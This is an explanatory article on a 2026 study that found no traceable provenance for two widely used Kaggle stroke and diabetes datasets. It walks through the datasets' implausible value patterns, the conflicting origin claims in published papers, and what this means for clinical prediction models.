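# Unreliable data provenance in two widely used stroke and diabetes datasets

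## The study, its two datasets and the checklist it used

At least 125 peer-reviewed papers on predicting stroke or diabetes use one or both of two free datasets of unknown origin from the website Kaggle. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, looked for information on when, where, why or how the records were collected and found none. They concluded that neither dataset should inform research or practice. They also found evidence that clinicians used three of the resulting models, a medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited models from the group.

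Alexander Gibson, the lead author, is a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. He wrote the paper with Nicole White and Adrian Barnett, also of QUT, and the medical statistician Gary Collins. By his account in Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026), Gibson needed data for his doctoral work on prediction models, found plenty on Kaggle, and then wondered where it had come from.

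### Clinical prediction models

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a person's chance of having, or later developing, a health condition. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) calls a model diagnostic if it estimates whether a condition is present, and prognostic if it estimates whether one will occur. Well-known examples are the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures caused by weak bones. Doctors use such estimates to help decide whether to order more tests or start treatment.

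Building one starts with a table of past patients. Here is an invented one:

| Patient | Age | High blood pressure | Blood glucose (mg/dL) | Stroke within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | no | 92 | no |
| B | 55 | yes | 110 | no |
| C | 63 | no | 101 | no |
| D | 71 | yes | 168 | yes |
| E | 79 | yes | 131 | yes |
| F | 82 | no | 97 | no |

Age, blood pressure and glucose are the predictors, meaning the pieces of information from which the model makes its estimate. The last column is the outcome. A real table would have hundreds or thousands of rows. In logistic regression, a standard method, the software gives each predictor a weight, adds up a score for every patient and converts the score into a probability. It settles on the weights that make the outcomes in the last column as probable as possible. Suppose the result were:

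score = −9 + 0.08 × age + 0.7 (if blood pressure is high) + 0.01 × glucose

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A new patient aged 70 with high blood pressure and a glucose level of 150 has a score of −1.2 and an estimated risk of about 23%. Someone aged 50 with normal blood pressure and a glucose level of 90 has an estimated risk below 2%. Machine-learning methods such as random forests, which combine many branching rules, use the same kind of table but usually don't produce a short formula that a reader could inspect.

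This arithmetic works whether or not patient D existed. If someone had typed in the six rows at random, or copied two of them a thousand times, the software would still have produced weights and used them to turn a new patient's details into a percentage.

### Data provenance

Data provenance is the record of who collected a dataset, from whom, when, where, why and how, and of any later changes. The public data from the International Stroke Trial have a good record. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes them as covering 19,435 patients with acute ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked vessel) in 36 countries, who entered the trial between January 1991 and May 1996. Staff recorded 25 clinical variables at entry, and the outcomes include death within six months. The University of Edinburgh hosts the file with a version number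 and a licence. A reader who doubts a figure in the file knows which trial to look up.

Most of that is unnecessary for a programming exercise, because a student can learn to fill in missing values or fit a random forest as well from invented patients as from real ones. But a clinical model will be applied to people who are not in the dataset, and its estimates can be trusted only if the data came from people similar enough to them, measured in a way that a clinic can repeat.

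A model's predictions can be badly wrong if the dataset doesn't record the units or timing of its measurements. Some countries report blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre and others in millimoles per litre, and 150 in the former is about 8.3 in the latter. Entering 8.3 in the invented formula above lowers the 70-year-old's predicted risk from 23% to about 7%. Blood glucose also often rises in the hours after a stroke, so if a hospital measured it on admission, the model has learned to recognise a consequence of stroke and will be of little use for warning healthy people. Nobody can rule that out without knowing when the glucose was measured. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* quotes a warning from Gibson and colleagues that poor predictions will deny some patients necessary treatment and give others treatment they do not need.

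### Kaggle and the two files

Kaggle is a Google-owned website where users upload datasets and compete at building models. It hosts over 550,000 datasets and has 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the platform relies on its community to report metadata (details describing a file) and provenance, so the stated origin of a dataset is the uploader's own account. Popular uploads earn their owners rankings and badges, which Barnett thinks some people put on their CVs.

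The stroke file has 12 columns and, according to *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization* (2026), 5,110 records. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026), a work on teaching machine learning to beginners, reproduces some rows from a modified copy. One row describes a married 67-year-old man who works in the private sector, lives in a town, used to smoke, and has heart disease but not high blood pressure. His average glucose level is listed as 228.69 without a unit, and his body mass index is blank. The row contains no date, hospital or country.

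The diabetes file is much larger. *Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models* (2025), one of the works that used it, lists 100,000 records with eight predictors and a column for whether the person has diabetes. The predictors include body mass index, blood glucose and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. Users have downloaded each file hundreds of thousands of times, according to Хусаинов's (2026) account of the study for the Russian site Medical Insider, *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности*.

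Either file might consist of synthetic data, meaning records that a person or program generated rather than measurements of real patients. Synthetic data are respectable, and Kaggle permits them. *A synthetic dataset for the exploration of survival* presents invented primary-care records on heart attacks and strokes for training analysts, with gaps and noise added deliberately to resemble real data. Uddin (2025), in *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset*, used the language model GPT-4o to generate 50,000 records imitating the Kaggle stroke file, whose own origin is unknown. Both have a provenance, because users can find out that the patients are invented and who invented them. The two Kaggle files lack even this information. If the uploaders had labelled them as synthetic, users would have known whether to build a medical tool on them.

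### TRIPOD+AI and the score of zero

To measure how much information was missing, Gibson and colleagues used TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test a clinical prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues published it in 2024 to replace a 2015 version that dealt mainly with regression. They put 65 candidate items to a panel of researchers, clinicians, journal editors, regulators and patients, and ended with 27 numbered items, several with lettered parts.

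The study scored nine items about provenance. Its abstract lists the missing details as when, where, why and how; Хусаинов adds who collected the records, which patients they covered and how anyone checked their quality. The table below puts six items on these points from the *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* into plain words. They may not all be among the nine that the study scored. The table also shows what a reader could learn about each item from the two Kaggle pages, according to Хусаинов and the study's abstract.

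| Item | What authors should report | What the Kaggle pages supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 5a | Where the data come from, why the authors used them, and how representative they are | Stroke: a private source. Diabetes: several healthcare providers, unnamed |
| 5b | The dates when collection began and ended | Nothing |
| 6a | The setting, with the number and location of centres | Nothing |
| 8a | What exactly the outcome is, and how and when someone assessed it | Stroke: no distinction between a blocked vessel and a bleed. Diabetes: no distinction between type 1 and type 2 |
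| 9b | What each predictor is, and how and when someone measured it | No units for some laboratory values |
| 17 | Which ethics committee approved the study, and whether participants consented | No way to check consent |

Other items cover the rules for including patients (6b) and any processing or quality checks before the analysis (7). Item 7 is easy to overlook, but readers would learn there whether someone had rounded ages, capped glucose values or filled in missing data.

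QUT (2026) reported that both datasets scored 0 out of 9. This marking was strict, since a more lenient marker might have given the diabetes dataset half a point because its page mentioned electronic health records from several providers. But the uploader declined to name the providers, so nobody can check the statement, which makes it little more useful to a clinician than no statement of origin.

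A more serious objection is that TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for reporting studies, and a Kaggle uploader has not done a study, so zero out of nine is an unfair judgment of the uploader's conduct. Someone who shares a table for practice has no target population or ethics committee to name. The person who uploaded the stroke file even warned users that the source was private and that the data were for education, not research.

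The score is better understood as a limit on what the 125 papers could truthfully report about their patients, which is next to nothing. Researchers who build a model on a downloaded file, without dealing with the hospital that produced it, can learn about the patients only from the download page. If that page gives no dates or places, honest researchers must omit them or say they are unknown. Хусаинов reports that the 125 papers included about 7% of the provenance details that TRIPOD+AI calls for, an average of less than one of the nine items per paper. It is odd that the figure is above zero at all. Some papers named sources, such as clinics in Bangladesh, that appear nowhere in the dataset's description, and Gibson and colleagues could not find out where those details came from.

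*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used a different public dataset of 1,000 records with the same defect, and reported the defect honestly. In a few sentences, the paper states that it could not be confirmed whether the measurements came from real patients, a partly synthetic process or a wholly synthetic one, and that the data were therefore treated only as a benchmark for comparing methods.

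Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician at KU Leuven who helped write TRIPOD+AI, told Retraction Watch that repositories cannot control how people use their data but should improve their documentation.

The TRIPOD+AI score measures only reporting, which is less than some of the press coverage suggested. A dataset could earn points for an invented hospital and dates, while real records uploaded without a description would earn none. Collins and colleagues were developing a separate tool, PROBAST+AI, for judging a study's quality and risk of bias. Evidence that something is wrong with the records themselves therefore has to come from the other half of the study, an examination of the values in each file, which found thousands of duplicate rows in the diabetes data and odd patterns in both datasets.

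Collins led the work on the checklist and co-wrote the study that applies it. The study recommends that journals make provenance reporting mandatory, and The Medical Republic quotes the authors pointing to TRIPOD+AI as the model, so Collins has some stake in the recommendation. His stake has little bearing on the score, since anyone can check the two Kaggle pages for a date or a hospital.

### How the researchers found the papers

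Gibson and colleagues chose the two datasets because they were large, public, widely used in published models and short of provenance information. Popularity was a sensible criterion, because an error in a file with hundreds of thousands of downloads can spread further than one in a rarely used file. But the zeros on the checklist are not very surprising, because the researchers chose the datasets partly for their missing provenance. The count of papers is more informative, because the selection criteria did not fix it at 125 rather than, say, 30.

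The researchers searched for works that mentioned either dataset and found 653. They removed conference abstracts, dissertations, preprints (papers posted before peer review) and other unsuitable material, and kept the peer-reviewed articles that developed or tested a clinical prediction model. Of the 125 that remained, 103 used the stroke data, 20 used the diabetes data and one used both. The remaining paper was a stroke study that a journal had already retracted by the time of the check. The research teams behind the papers came from 32 countries. The count of 125 is a minimum for how often people have built medical models on these datasets, because it excludes preprints and dissertations and the search could only find papers that identified their dataset.

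The researchers recorded which provenance details each article gave and whether it made practical recommendations, which 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles did. They also checked for ethics statements, which most articles lacked. They then looked for the models in clinics, online calculators, patents, review articles and policy documents, and found traces of them in all but the policy documents.

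The study examined two hand-picked files out of more than half a million, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Barnett and Gibson believe it may extend to thousands of papers across several repositories, and they may well be right. Gibson told The Medical Republic that the team is now working on a follow-up to estimate how many prediction models use data of unknown provenance.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove the records are artificial. They expressed their suspicion with varying firmness over the months in which the study came out. The first version appeared in February 2026 on the medical preprint site medRxiv and counted 124 papers. Its abstract, as quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), described both datasets as "likely to be simulated or fabricated". In April the journalist Mohana Basu covered the preprint for *Nature*, and according to the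 account that Duke AI Health excerpted, Barnett's team still suspected fabrication. The peer-reviewed version went online in BMC Medicine on 4 June, with the count at 125. QUT's press release is dated 10 July, and most general coverage, such as ThePrint's *AI models to predict stroke, diabetes were built on unverifiable data* (2026), dates from that month.

The journal's abstract no longer includes the words "simulated or fabricated" and states only that the authors could not verify the authenticity of either dataset. According to Хусаинов, the full peer-reviewed paper still describes the distributions of glucose, HbA1c and body mass index in the diabetes file as biologically implausible, and still raises the possibility that someone simulated, altered or fabricated the data.

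## The diabetes dataset and its implausible measurements

The diabetes file is a table of 100,000 rows that the Kaggle user iammustafatz uploaded as a "Diabetes prediction dataset". Its nine columns are gender, age, high blood pressure, heart disease, smoking history, body mass index, HbA1c, blood glucose and whether the person has diabetes. *Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models* reports 8,500 people with diabetes and 91,500 without. It lists glucose in mg/dL, HbA1c in percent and, presumably by mistake, age in days.

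*Description of Diabetes Prediction*, a copy of the text on the Kaggle page, names no hospital, country or year. Researchers who took the diabetes file for clinical data were following the uploader, who describes it there as data "from patients" and suggests that models built on it could help healthcare professionals find people at risk and develop personalised treatment plans.

The totals are suspiciously round, with exactly 8,500 diabetes cases in 100,000 records. If 8.5% of a population had diabetes, the number of cases in a random sample of 100,000 people would usually differ from 8,500 by dozens, and would be exactly 8,500 only about once in 220 samples. Somebody probably fixed the totals in advance. They could have drawn 8,500 real patients with diabetes and 91,500 without from a larger database. But the share with diabetes would then reflect that person's choice, and a model trained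 on the file could overestimate or underestimate everyone's risk.

### Eighteen values for 100,000 people

Laboratories usually report HbA1c to one decimal place, so results between 4.0% and 12.0% can take 81 values. In a group of 100,000 people that included thousands with diabetes, nearly all of those values would appear. Glucose reported in whole milligrams per decilitre can take 241 values between 60 and 300.

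The file contains only 18 different values of HbA1c and 18 of glucose, so on average more than 5,500 people share each value. The two counts come from *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure in which an emergency physician and an AI researcher went through the preprint. Gibson told Retraction Watch that anybody doing basic checks would have seen instantly that the datasets do not look real. That is fair for this anomaly, because counting the distinct values in a column takes one line of code.

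Simulated data don't normally look like this either. *PRIME-CVD* (2026), an openly synthetic dataset for teaching, draws each person's HbA1c from a bell curve. The curve has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 0.6 for people without diabetes, and a mean of 7.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2 for people with it. Drawing values this way for 91,500 people without diabetes and 8,500 with it, then rounding to one decimal place, would produce roughly 90 distinct values. Whoever made the Kaggle file either picked values from a short list or reduced the number of distinct values in the columns afterwards.

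### Glucose and HbA1c should rise together

HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached. It reflects average glucose because the cells circulate for months. A standard formula converts it into an estimated average in mg/dL:

estimated average glucose = 28.7 × HbA1c − 46.7

An HbA1c of 6 corresponds to an average of about 126 mg/dL, and an HbA1c of 9 to about 212.

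A single glucose reading can be far from a person's average. Glucose rises after a meal and falls after exercise or a dose of insulin, so a person with an HbA1c of 6 might have a reading of 100 before breakfast and 170 after lunch. These swings are large enough that forecasting them is its own research field. *Glucose-ML* (2025) compares short-term forecasts on ten public datasets that follow people with diabetes over time. If the Kaggle file had only ten patients, a poor match between their HbA1c and glucose would be weak evidence of a problem with the data.

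In a large group, the swings mostly cancel out. Suppose 5,000 people have an HbA1c of 6 and another 5,000 have an HbA1c of 9, and single readings typically stray from a person's own average by 60 mg/dL. If staff took the readings at random times of day, each group's mean would fall within about 2 mg/dL of the formula's value, so the second group would average about 86 mg/dL more than the first. If staff took all the readings before breakfast, both means would be lower, but the second would still be well above the first.

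Glucose and HbA1c are related in real hospital records. *Predicting Current Glycated Hemoglobin Levels in Adults From Electronic Health Records* re-tested a model that estimates HbA1c from routine information, using records from National Guard hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2016 and 2018. One of the model's predictors is a glucose reading taken at no particular time of day, which suggests that such readings are related to HbA1c.

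The hosts of Code & Cure report that HbA1c and blood glucose are not strongly associated in the Kaggle file. One possible innocent reason is that more than nine-tenths of the people in the file don't have diabetes, and HbA1c varies so little among healthy people that ordinary swings in glucose can hide the relationship. But the 8,500 people with diabetes should tend to have high values in both columns, and that alone should produce a clear association across the whole file. The weak association is therefore a worse sign than the short list of values, because it concerns how the human body works and not just how someone recorded the numbers.

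### Body mass index

The link between HbA1c and body mass index is also weaker than the hosts expected, but this is less persuasive evidence of a problem. Obesity raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, and the model re-tested on the Saudi records uses body mass index as a predictor, so a large sample of real patients should show some association. The association need not be strong, because many heavy people have normal glucose and many people with diabetes take drugs that lower it. The file also doesn't separate type 2 diabetes from type 1, an autoimmune disease that often affects slim people. On its own, a weak link with body mass index would justify little more than asking the uploader about the patients.

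### Missing values and duplicate rows

Hospital records have many gaps. The physician on Code & Cure said there is "just like no way" to have a height and weight for every one of 50,000 patients. The Saudi records had no information on smoking, and the researchers had to calculate body mass index because it was not in the data.

*Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models* reports no missing values in any of the nine columns of the Kaggle file. The file is slightly less complete than that, because the smoking column has a "No Info" category, which a routine search for blanks doesn't count as missing. The other eight columns have no such category, and it's hard to believe that a group of healthcare providers measured HbA1c, glucose and body mass index in all 100,000 patients.

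A table without gaps can still come from real people, because researchers often tidy data before analysing them. *Machine Learning–Based Hyperglycemia Prediction*, a study of people without a diabetes diagnosis, replaced missing numbers with the column's average and missing categories with the most common one, then deleted duplicate rows and outliers. The paper describes these steps, but if someone cleaned the Kaggle file, they left no account of it. The method matters. In the physician's example, deleting every patient without a recorded weight could remove most of the patients of a clinic in a poor neighbourhood that had no scales.

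The file has thousands of duplicate rows. Duplicates can arise when someone exports the same records from a real database twice, or when two patients happen to have the same values. The file has no column for a patient number, so a user can't tell these cases apart.

Many rows can match by coincidence when the columns have so few values. The file's 100,000 rows form about five billion pairs. If the 18 values in each laboratory column were equally common and the two columns were unrelated, one pair in 324 would agree on both HbA1c and glucose, which is about 15 million pairs. Requiring the same gender, the same age in years (out of 80) and the same smoking category (out of six) would leave about 16,000 pairs. The three yes-or-no columns would remove few of these, since most people have none of the conditions.

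That leaves body mass index to tell the pairs apart. If it had several hundred equally common values, a few dozen pairs would match completely. If someone had filled in the same figure for a quarter of the patients, about a thousand would. Both estimates are low, because real categories are not equally common, which produces more matches. So the duplicates could come largely from the short lists of values and some filling-in, in which case they are hardly separate evidence that something is wrong. Anyone with the file can check for filling-in by counting how often each body mass index occurs.

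### What could have produced these patterns

Some of the possible explanations are innocent, and each would leave different traces in the data. The table omits fabrication because a fabricator could use any of these methods.

| Explanation | Few distinct values | Weak link between HbA1c and glucose | No blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Yes | No | No |
| Grouping values into bands for privacy | Yes | No | No |
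| Filling gaps with an average | No | Only if most values were missing | Yes |
| Swapping real values between patients | No | Yes | No |
| Generating each column separately from a short list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating patients with a model trained on real records | No | No | Usually |

Rounding could easily explain the number of values. Glucose readings between 80 and 250, rounded to the nearest 10, take exactly 18 values. An organisation might also have grouped readings into bands so that nobody could identify a patient from an unusual result. But a person with an HbA1c of 9 would still be in a higher band than someone with an HbA1c of 6, and the same goes for their glucose. Either method would only slightly weaken the relationship between the columns.

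Filling gaps with an average weakens the correlation between two columns. Correlation measures how closely the columns follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no such relationship and 1 a perfect rising one. If the gaps occur at random and a share *f* of one column is filled with its average, its correlation with another column shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *f*). Filling half of the glucose values would reduce a correlation of 0.7 to about 0.5. Reducing it to 0.2 would require filling 92% of the column, and a single value would then dominate the column.

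Swapping values between people would break the relationship completely. Organisations that release confidential data sometimes do this so that each column keeps its original spread while no row describes a real person. A badly joined table can have the same effect by accident. Neither would reduce the number of distinct values to 18, so if the values were swapped, someone must also have rounded or grouped them.

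Crude synthetic generation is the only explanation in the table that covers all three patterns on its own. A short program could give each patient a diabetes status and then choose an HbA1c and a glucose level from separate lists. *PRIME-CVD* similarly generates HbA1c from diabetes status alone. In data made this way, a person with diabetes and a very high HbA1c is no more likely than other people with diabetes to have a very high glucose level, unless the programmer adds that link.

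Better methods of generating synthetic data would not have left such obvious defects. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* describes a neural network that was trained on records of people with diabetes, drawn from a cohort of 908,673, and then used to generate 800,000 artificial patients. Each run took more than three days of computing. Models that used the artificial patients predicted about as well as models that used the real ones. If the Kaggle file is synthetic, its maker probably used a much simpler method.

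A file can therefore pass all of these checks and still be fake. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* tested this with genetic measurements from tumours of the womb lining. The researchers made fake samples by generating random numbers, by reusing values from real samples, and by deleting values and having software estimate them. On a plot that places similar samples close together, the random fakes were far from the real data, while the other two kinds clustered tightly with it. Tumour genetics data are very different from a nine-column table, but the same problem applies to both. Checks like the ones on the Kaggle file catch careless work, but passing them is only weak evidence that the patients exist.

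The smoking column is slight evidence that the dataset was not entirely invented. Its categories are "never", "former", "current", "not current", "ever" and "No Info", and a person who has given up smoking fits three of them. Someone inventing the column would more likely have chosen categories that don't overlap. Overlap would be expected after merging records from several clinics, which is roughly where the uploader claimed the data came from. Some columns may be real, and someone may have added or replaced the laboratory values later.

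The evidence therefore suggests that the laboratory values are artificial, but they could be real measurements that someone grouped, filled in and scrambled. The two are about equally bad for a doctor, because a model trained on scrambled measurements learns relationships that do not exist in patients, even if every number in the file once came from a blood sample.

It is also impossible to tell from the numbers whether anyone meant to deceive. The same program could produce an honest practice dataset or a fraudulent one, depending on how its author described the data. The uploader presented the records as coming from patients. That would be false if a program had generated them, but the uploader may have got the file from someone else and believed the records were real.

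That is a good reason for Gibson and colleagues to say only that the authenticity of the data "could not be verified". The abstract describes their checks as exploratory analyses, meaning that they looked for odd patterns and did not run a test with a known false-alarm rate. Proof would have to come from outside the file, for example from a hospital that recognised its records or a programmer who produced the code.

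Journals can retract a paper without that proof. On 3 June 2026, *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper by Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues that had used both Kaggle datasets. The *Retraction Note* (2026) explains that the datasets' "provenance and validity cannot be confirmed", but does not say whether the patients were real.

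## The stroke dataset and its conflicting origin stories

The stroke file has 5,110 records, 249 of them (4.9%) for people who had a stroke. Their average age was 67.7, compared with 41.9 for everyone else, according to *Benchmarking Ensemble Machine Learning Algorithms for the Early Prediction of Stroke* (2026), a preprint that used the file. They were also three times as likely to have high blood pressure and four times as likely to have heart disease. Doctors would expect all of these differences. The stroke file therefore lacks the worst defect of the diabetes file, in which two measurements that should rise together barely do.

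The Kaggle user fedesoriano uploaded the file. *Stroke Data*, a teaching copy of the text on the Kaggle page, lists the 12 columns: an identifier, gender, age, high blood pressure, heart disease, whether the person has ever married, type of work, rural or urban residence, average glucose, body mass index, smoking status and stroke. One of the types of work is "children", so the file includes children. The text doesn't give the number of readings in each glucose average or the period they cover.

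Below the list of columns, fedesoriano wrote "(Confidential Source) - Use only for educational purposes", and asked anyone using the dataset "in your research" to credit the author. A researcher could in good faith have read that request as permission to use the dataset, but permission is not evidence about the patients, and readers cannot check a confidential source. *Stroke Prediction Dataset* (2024), a copy of the listing on an Indonesian data portal, includes fedesoriano's links to other datasets on electron collisions, hepatitis C and Spanish wine. fedesoriano was probably a collector of practice files who had no part in treating the patients.

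Retraction Watch reports that, besides the duplicates, Gibson and Barnett found very few missing values in the two datasets. The lack of missing values is less striking in the stroke file, where about 200 people have no body mass index and some have an "Unknown" smoking status. But everyone in the file has an average glucose level, including the children, which would be surprising in routine medical records.

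The blood pressure column is also odd. Only 26.5% of the people with a stroke have high blood pressure, whereas in most studies of real stroke patients more than half do. The column might record something narrower, such as treatment for high blood pressure, but the Kaggle text doesn't define it. These oddities are less damaging than the 18 HbA1c values in the diabetes file, and the main reason to doubt the stroke file is its missing history.

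### Four origins for one file

Researchers who used the file have given it at least four origins. Retraction Watch reports that two papers attributed the data to clinics in Bangladesh, one to "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the World Health Organization, one to clinical volunteers, and one to electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Barnett said most of these authors were "clearly lying", because they named different sources for the same dataset.

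It is far more likely that most of these stories are false than that they fit together, which would require something like McKinsey having obtained volunteers' records from clinics in Bangladesh. But some authors may have been careless rather than knowingly stating something false or making it up.

The WHO claim could have come from a misreading of the Kaggle text, which opens with a WHO statistic that stroke is the second leading cause of death. A hasty author could have thought the patient data came from the WHO too. The McKinsey claim has appeared in papers since 2019, so later authors could have copied it. Nothing in the Kaggle text resembles the claims about Bangladesh or the volunteers, so Barnett's accusation is more plausible for those, although their authors might have confused the file with another stroke dataset.

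Another possibility is that some of the papers came from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers and sell authorship. A writer who had never opened the file would have to invent a source for it. In *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, the pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde (2026) suspects that mills wrote many of the papers based on Kaggle's health data, and points to irrelevant citations and contradictory descriptions of data. Most of the post's detailed examples are medical imaging papers, so it is weak evidence about the papers that used the stroke table.

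Authors can also embellish a file's origins without naming a false hospital. The benchmarking preprint describes the 5,110 people as a "retrospective multi-center cohort" from a McKinsey repository, but for the data it cites only fedesoriano's page, which mentions neither McKinsey nor any medical centre. It also states that the study, which nobody is known to have done, included all adults with complete data on the main predictors. Yet it lists "Children" among the types of work and explains how the missing body mass indexes were filled in. Because it is a preprint, it does not count towards the 125 papers.

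One of the papers that Gibson and Barnett found did acknowledge that the data had no known provenance. Its authors still made clinical recommendations.

### Tracing the McKinsey claim

McKinsey is the only one of the four origins with any documentation. *Predicting Stroke from Electronic Health Records* (Nwosu, Dev and colleagues, 2019) used 29,072 records from Kaggle with the same 12 columns, and stated that McKinsey had released them for a healthcare hackathon, a short programming contest.

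A larger version was on Kaggle by the end of that year. Jagwani's (2019) master's thesis, *Identifying the Patients at Risk of Stroke Using Anomaly Detection*, used 43,400 records from the Kaggle user asaumya. The web address of asaumya's page includes the words "patient data train and test set". This fits the hackathon story, because contest organisers often give competitors a training set with the outcomes and a test set without them.

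| Version | Records | Strokes | Share with a stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagwani | 43,400 | 783 | 1.8% |
| Nwosu and colleagues | 29,072 | 548 | 1.9% |
| fedesoriano's upload | 5,110 | 249 | 4.9% |

The 29,072 records are probably the 43,400 without the incomplete rows. Jagwani counted 13,292 records with no smoking status and 1,462 with no body mass index. If the two kinds of gap were unrelated, deleting every record that had either would leave

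43,400 × (1 − 13,292/43,400) × (1 − 1,462/43,400) ≈ 29,094

which is only 22 more than Nwosu and colleagues had.

It is less clear how fedesoriano's file relates to the larger ones. A random sample of 5,110 people from the 43,400 would include about 92 with a stroke, but the file has 249. If somebody cut the small file from the large one, they kept about 32% of the people with a stroke and 11% of the others, and did not record why. The small file might instead be a separate table with the same columns. Both files have an identifier column, so anyone with both could look for matching patients.

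If somebody favoured people with strokes when selecting records for the small file, a model trained on it would predict a 10% risk for a person whose risk, judged by the larger table, was about 4%.

By 2022, the McKinsey story had become attached to fedesoriano's upload. In *A predictive analytics approach for stroke prediction using machine learning*, Dev, Wang and colleagues (2022) again analysed 29,072 records and credited McKinsey, but their link to the data leads to fedesoriano's page, which offers 5,110 records. A reader who downloads these may reasonably believe that they came from McKinsey. An honest author could have repeated the claim for this reason, although checking the number of records would have revealed the mismatch.

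Researchers also gave assurances about the ethics of the data. Nwosu and colleagues wrote that the publishers had dealt with ethical requirements under data protection law. Dev and colleagues wrote that the publisher had met them to "the highest standards". Jagwani wrote that the data complied with European privacy rules because the source had anonymised them. None of them cited an ethics approval or named a hospital that could have given one.

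The dataset can't be traced back further than the contest itself. Analytics Vidhya's *McKinsey Analytics Online Hackathon* (2018) advertises a 24-hour online event on 14 and 15 April, through which McKinsey hoped to recruit data scientists. The best competitors would get interviews, and the winner would also get a trip to a conference. The page describes the company and the job at length but gives no source for the data. McKinsey may have had real records from a client, or somebody may have simulated them for the contest, which would have been a sensible way to test applicants.

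There is decent evidence that a table with these columns was used in a McKinsey contest, but none about who collected the data or whether the patients are real. It is also unclear why fedesoriano would call the source confidential if it was a publicly advertised contest.

### Copies in other repositories

Researchers and hobbyists have since posted similar tables in several other places. The catalogue entry for *Data for* (Liu, Fan and Wu, 2019), in the repository Mendeley Data, describes it as a "basic dataset of stroke prediction". Almustafa (2025) deposited *Predicting Stroke Risk Dataset*, a table of 5,110 records, in the repository Figshare. *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026), also on Mendeley Data, repeats fedesoriano's description of the columns almost word for word.

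Some people have also changed the data. The uploader of *Brain Stroke Prediction Dataset* replaced 210 missing numbers with estimates from a regression model. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) merged three Kaggle datasets, one of them on stroke, into 143,960 "patient records". Merging the files can't show where any of them came from, and it makes a faulty source harder to find.

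The copies also make misuse harder to count, because an author who downloads one from Figshare or Mendeley may never mention Kaggle.

### A prediction without dates

fedesoriano wrote that the file is for predicting whether a patient "is likely to get stroke", but defined the last column as 1 if the patient "had a stroke". The first phrase is about the future and the second about the past. The file has no dates, so nobody can tell whether a person's stroke came before or after the measurements.

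To forecast strokes, researchers record the details of people who have not had one, follow them for a fixed period and note who has one. *Prediction models for incident stroke in the community* (Haris, Romer and Younsi, 2026) reviews models for predicting these new cases, which epidemiologists call incident strokes. If somebody filled in the Kaggle table after the strokes, a model trained on it learns to recognise people who have already had a stroke.

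Some of the predictors, like a glucose level measured in hospital, could then be results of the stroke. Sutcu and colleagues (2025) found strokes in 7.91% of former smokers but in less than 6% of current smokers in a dataset of 5,110 records. This may be because former smokers are older, but many people also quit smoking because they have had a stroke. A model would then predict a higher risk of stroke for people who quit. If the records had dates, an analyst could use only what doctors knew before the stroke.

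A table compiled afterwards might also leave out the people who died. Suppose that 1,000 people have high blood pressure and 1,000 don't, and that over ten years 100 of the first group and 50 of the second have a stroke, so high blood pressure doubles the risk. If the strokes kill 50 people in the first group and 10 in the second, a survey of the survivors would find strokes in 50 of 950 people with high blood pressure (5.3%) and in 40 of 990 without it (4.0%). High blood pressure would seem to raise the risk by only about 30%, because the survey missed the fatal strokes.

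Even if every measurement came before the stroke, the model's percentages would not refer to a specified period. A 5% risk of stroke within a year is alarming, while the same risk over 30 years may be unremarkable. The benchmarking preprint proposes that software flag patients whose predicted probability is above 1% and give them priority for preventive measures such as artery scans or cholesterol-lowering drugs, but it gives no period for that 1%. By the preprint's own figures, the rule would flag nearly half of the people in the file.

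Sutcu and colleagues also used survival modelling, which estimates the time until an event happens. Age is the only column in the Kaggle file that resembles a time. For someone with a past stroke, that would be their age when somebody filled in the record, which could be decades after the stroke.

Comparisons with better-documented data have the same problem. Shaabeth and Lafta (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Data Source Heterogeneity*, compared the Kaggle file with data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of cardiovascular disease. The outcome in their Framingham data was coronary heart disease within ten years, which they renamed "stroke", arguing that the two diseases share many causes. They listed stroke rates of 4.87% for Kaggle and 15.19% for Framingham, but the Kaggle figure covers an unknown period and the Framingham figure is the ten-year rate of coronary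 heart disease.

### Why 95% accuracy can be worthless

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. In the Kaggle file, 4,861 of the 5,110 people did not have a stroke, so a model that always predicts "no stroke" has an accuracy of 95.1% even though it misses all 249 people who had a stroke.

In *Advancing Tabular Stroke Modelling Through a Novel Hybrid Architecture and Feature‑Selection Synergy*, Islam, Chowdhury and Das (2025) complained that most models built on such tables remain below 95% accuracy, which they thought limited the models' practical use. Their table had 4,981 records and may be a version of the Kaggle file. If it had a similar share of strokes, a model could reach about 95% accuracy by predicting "no stroke" for every record.

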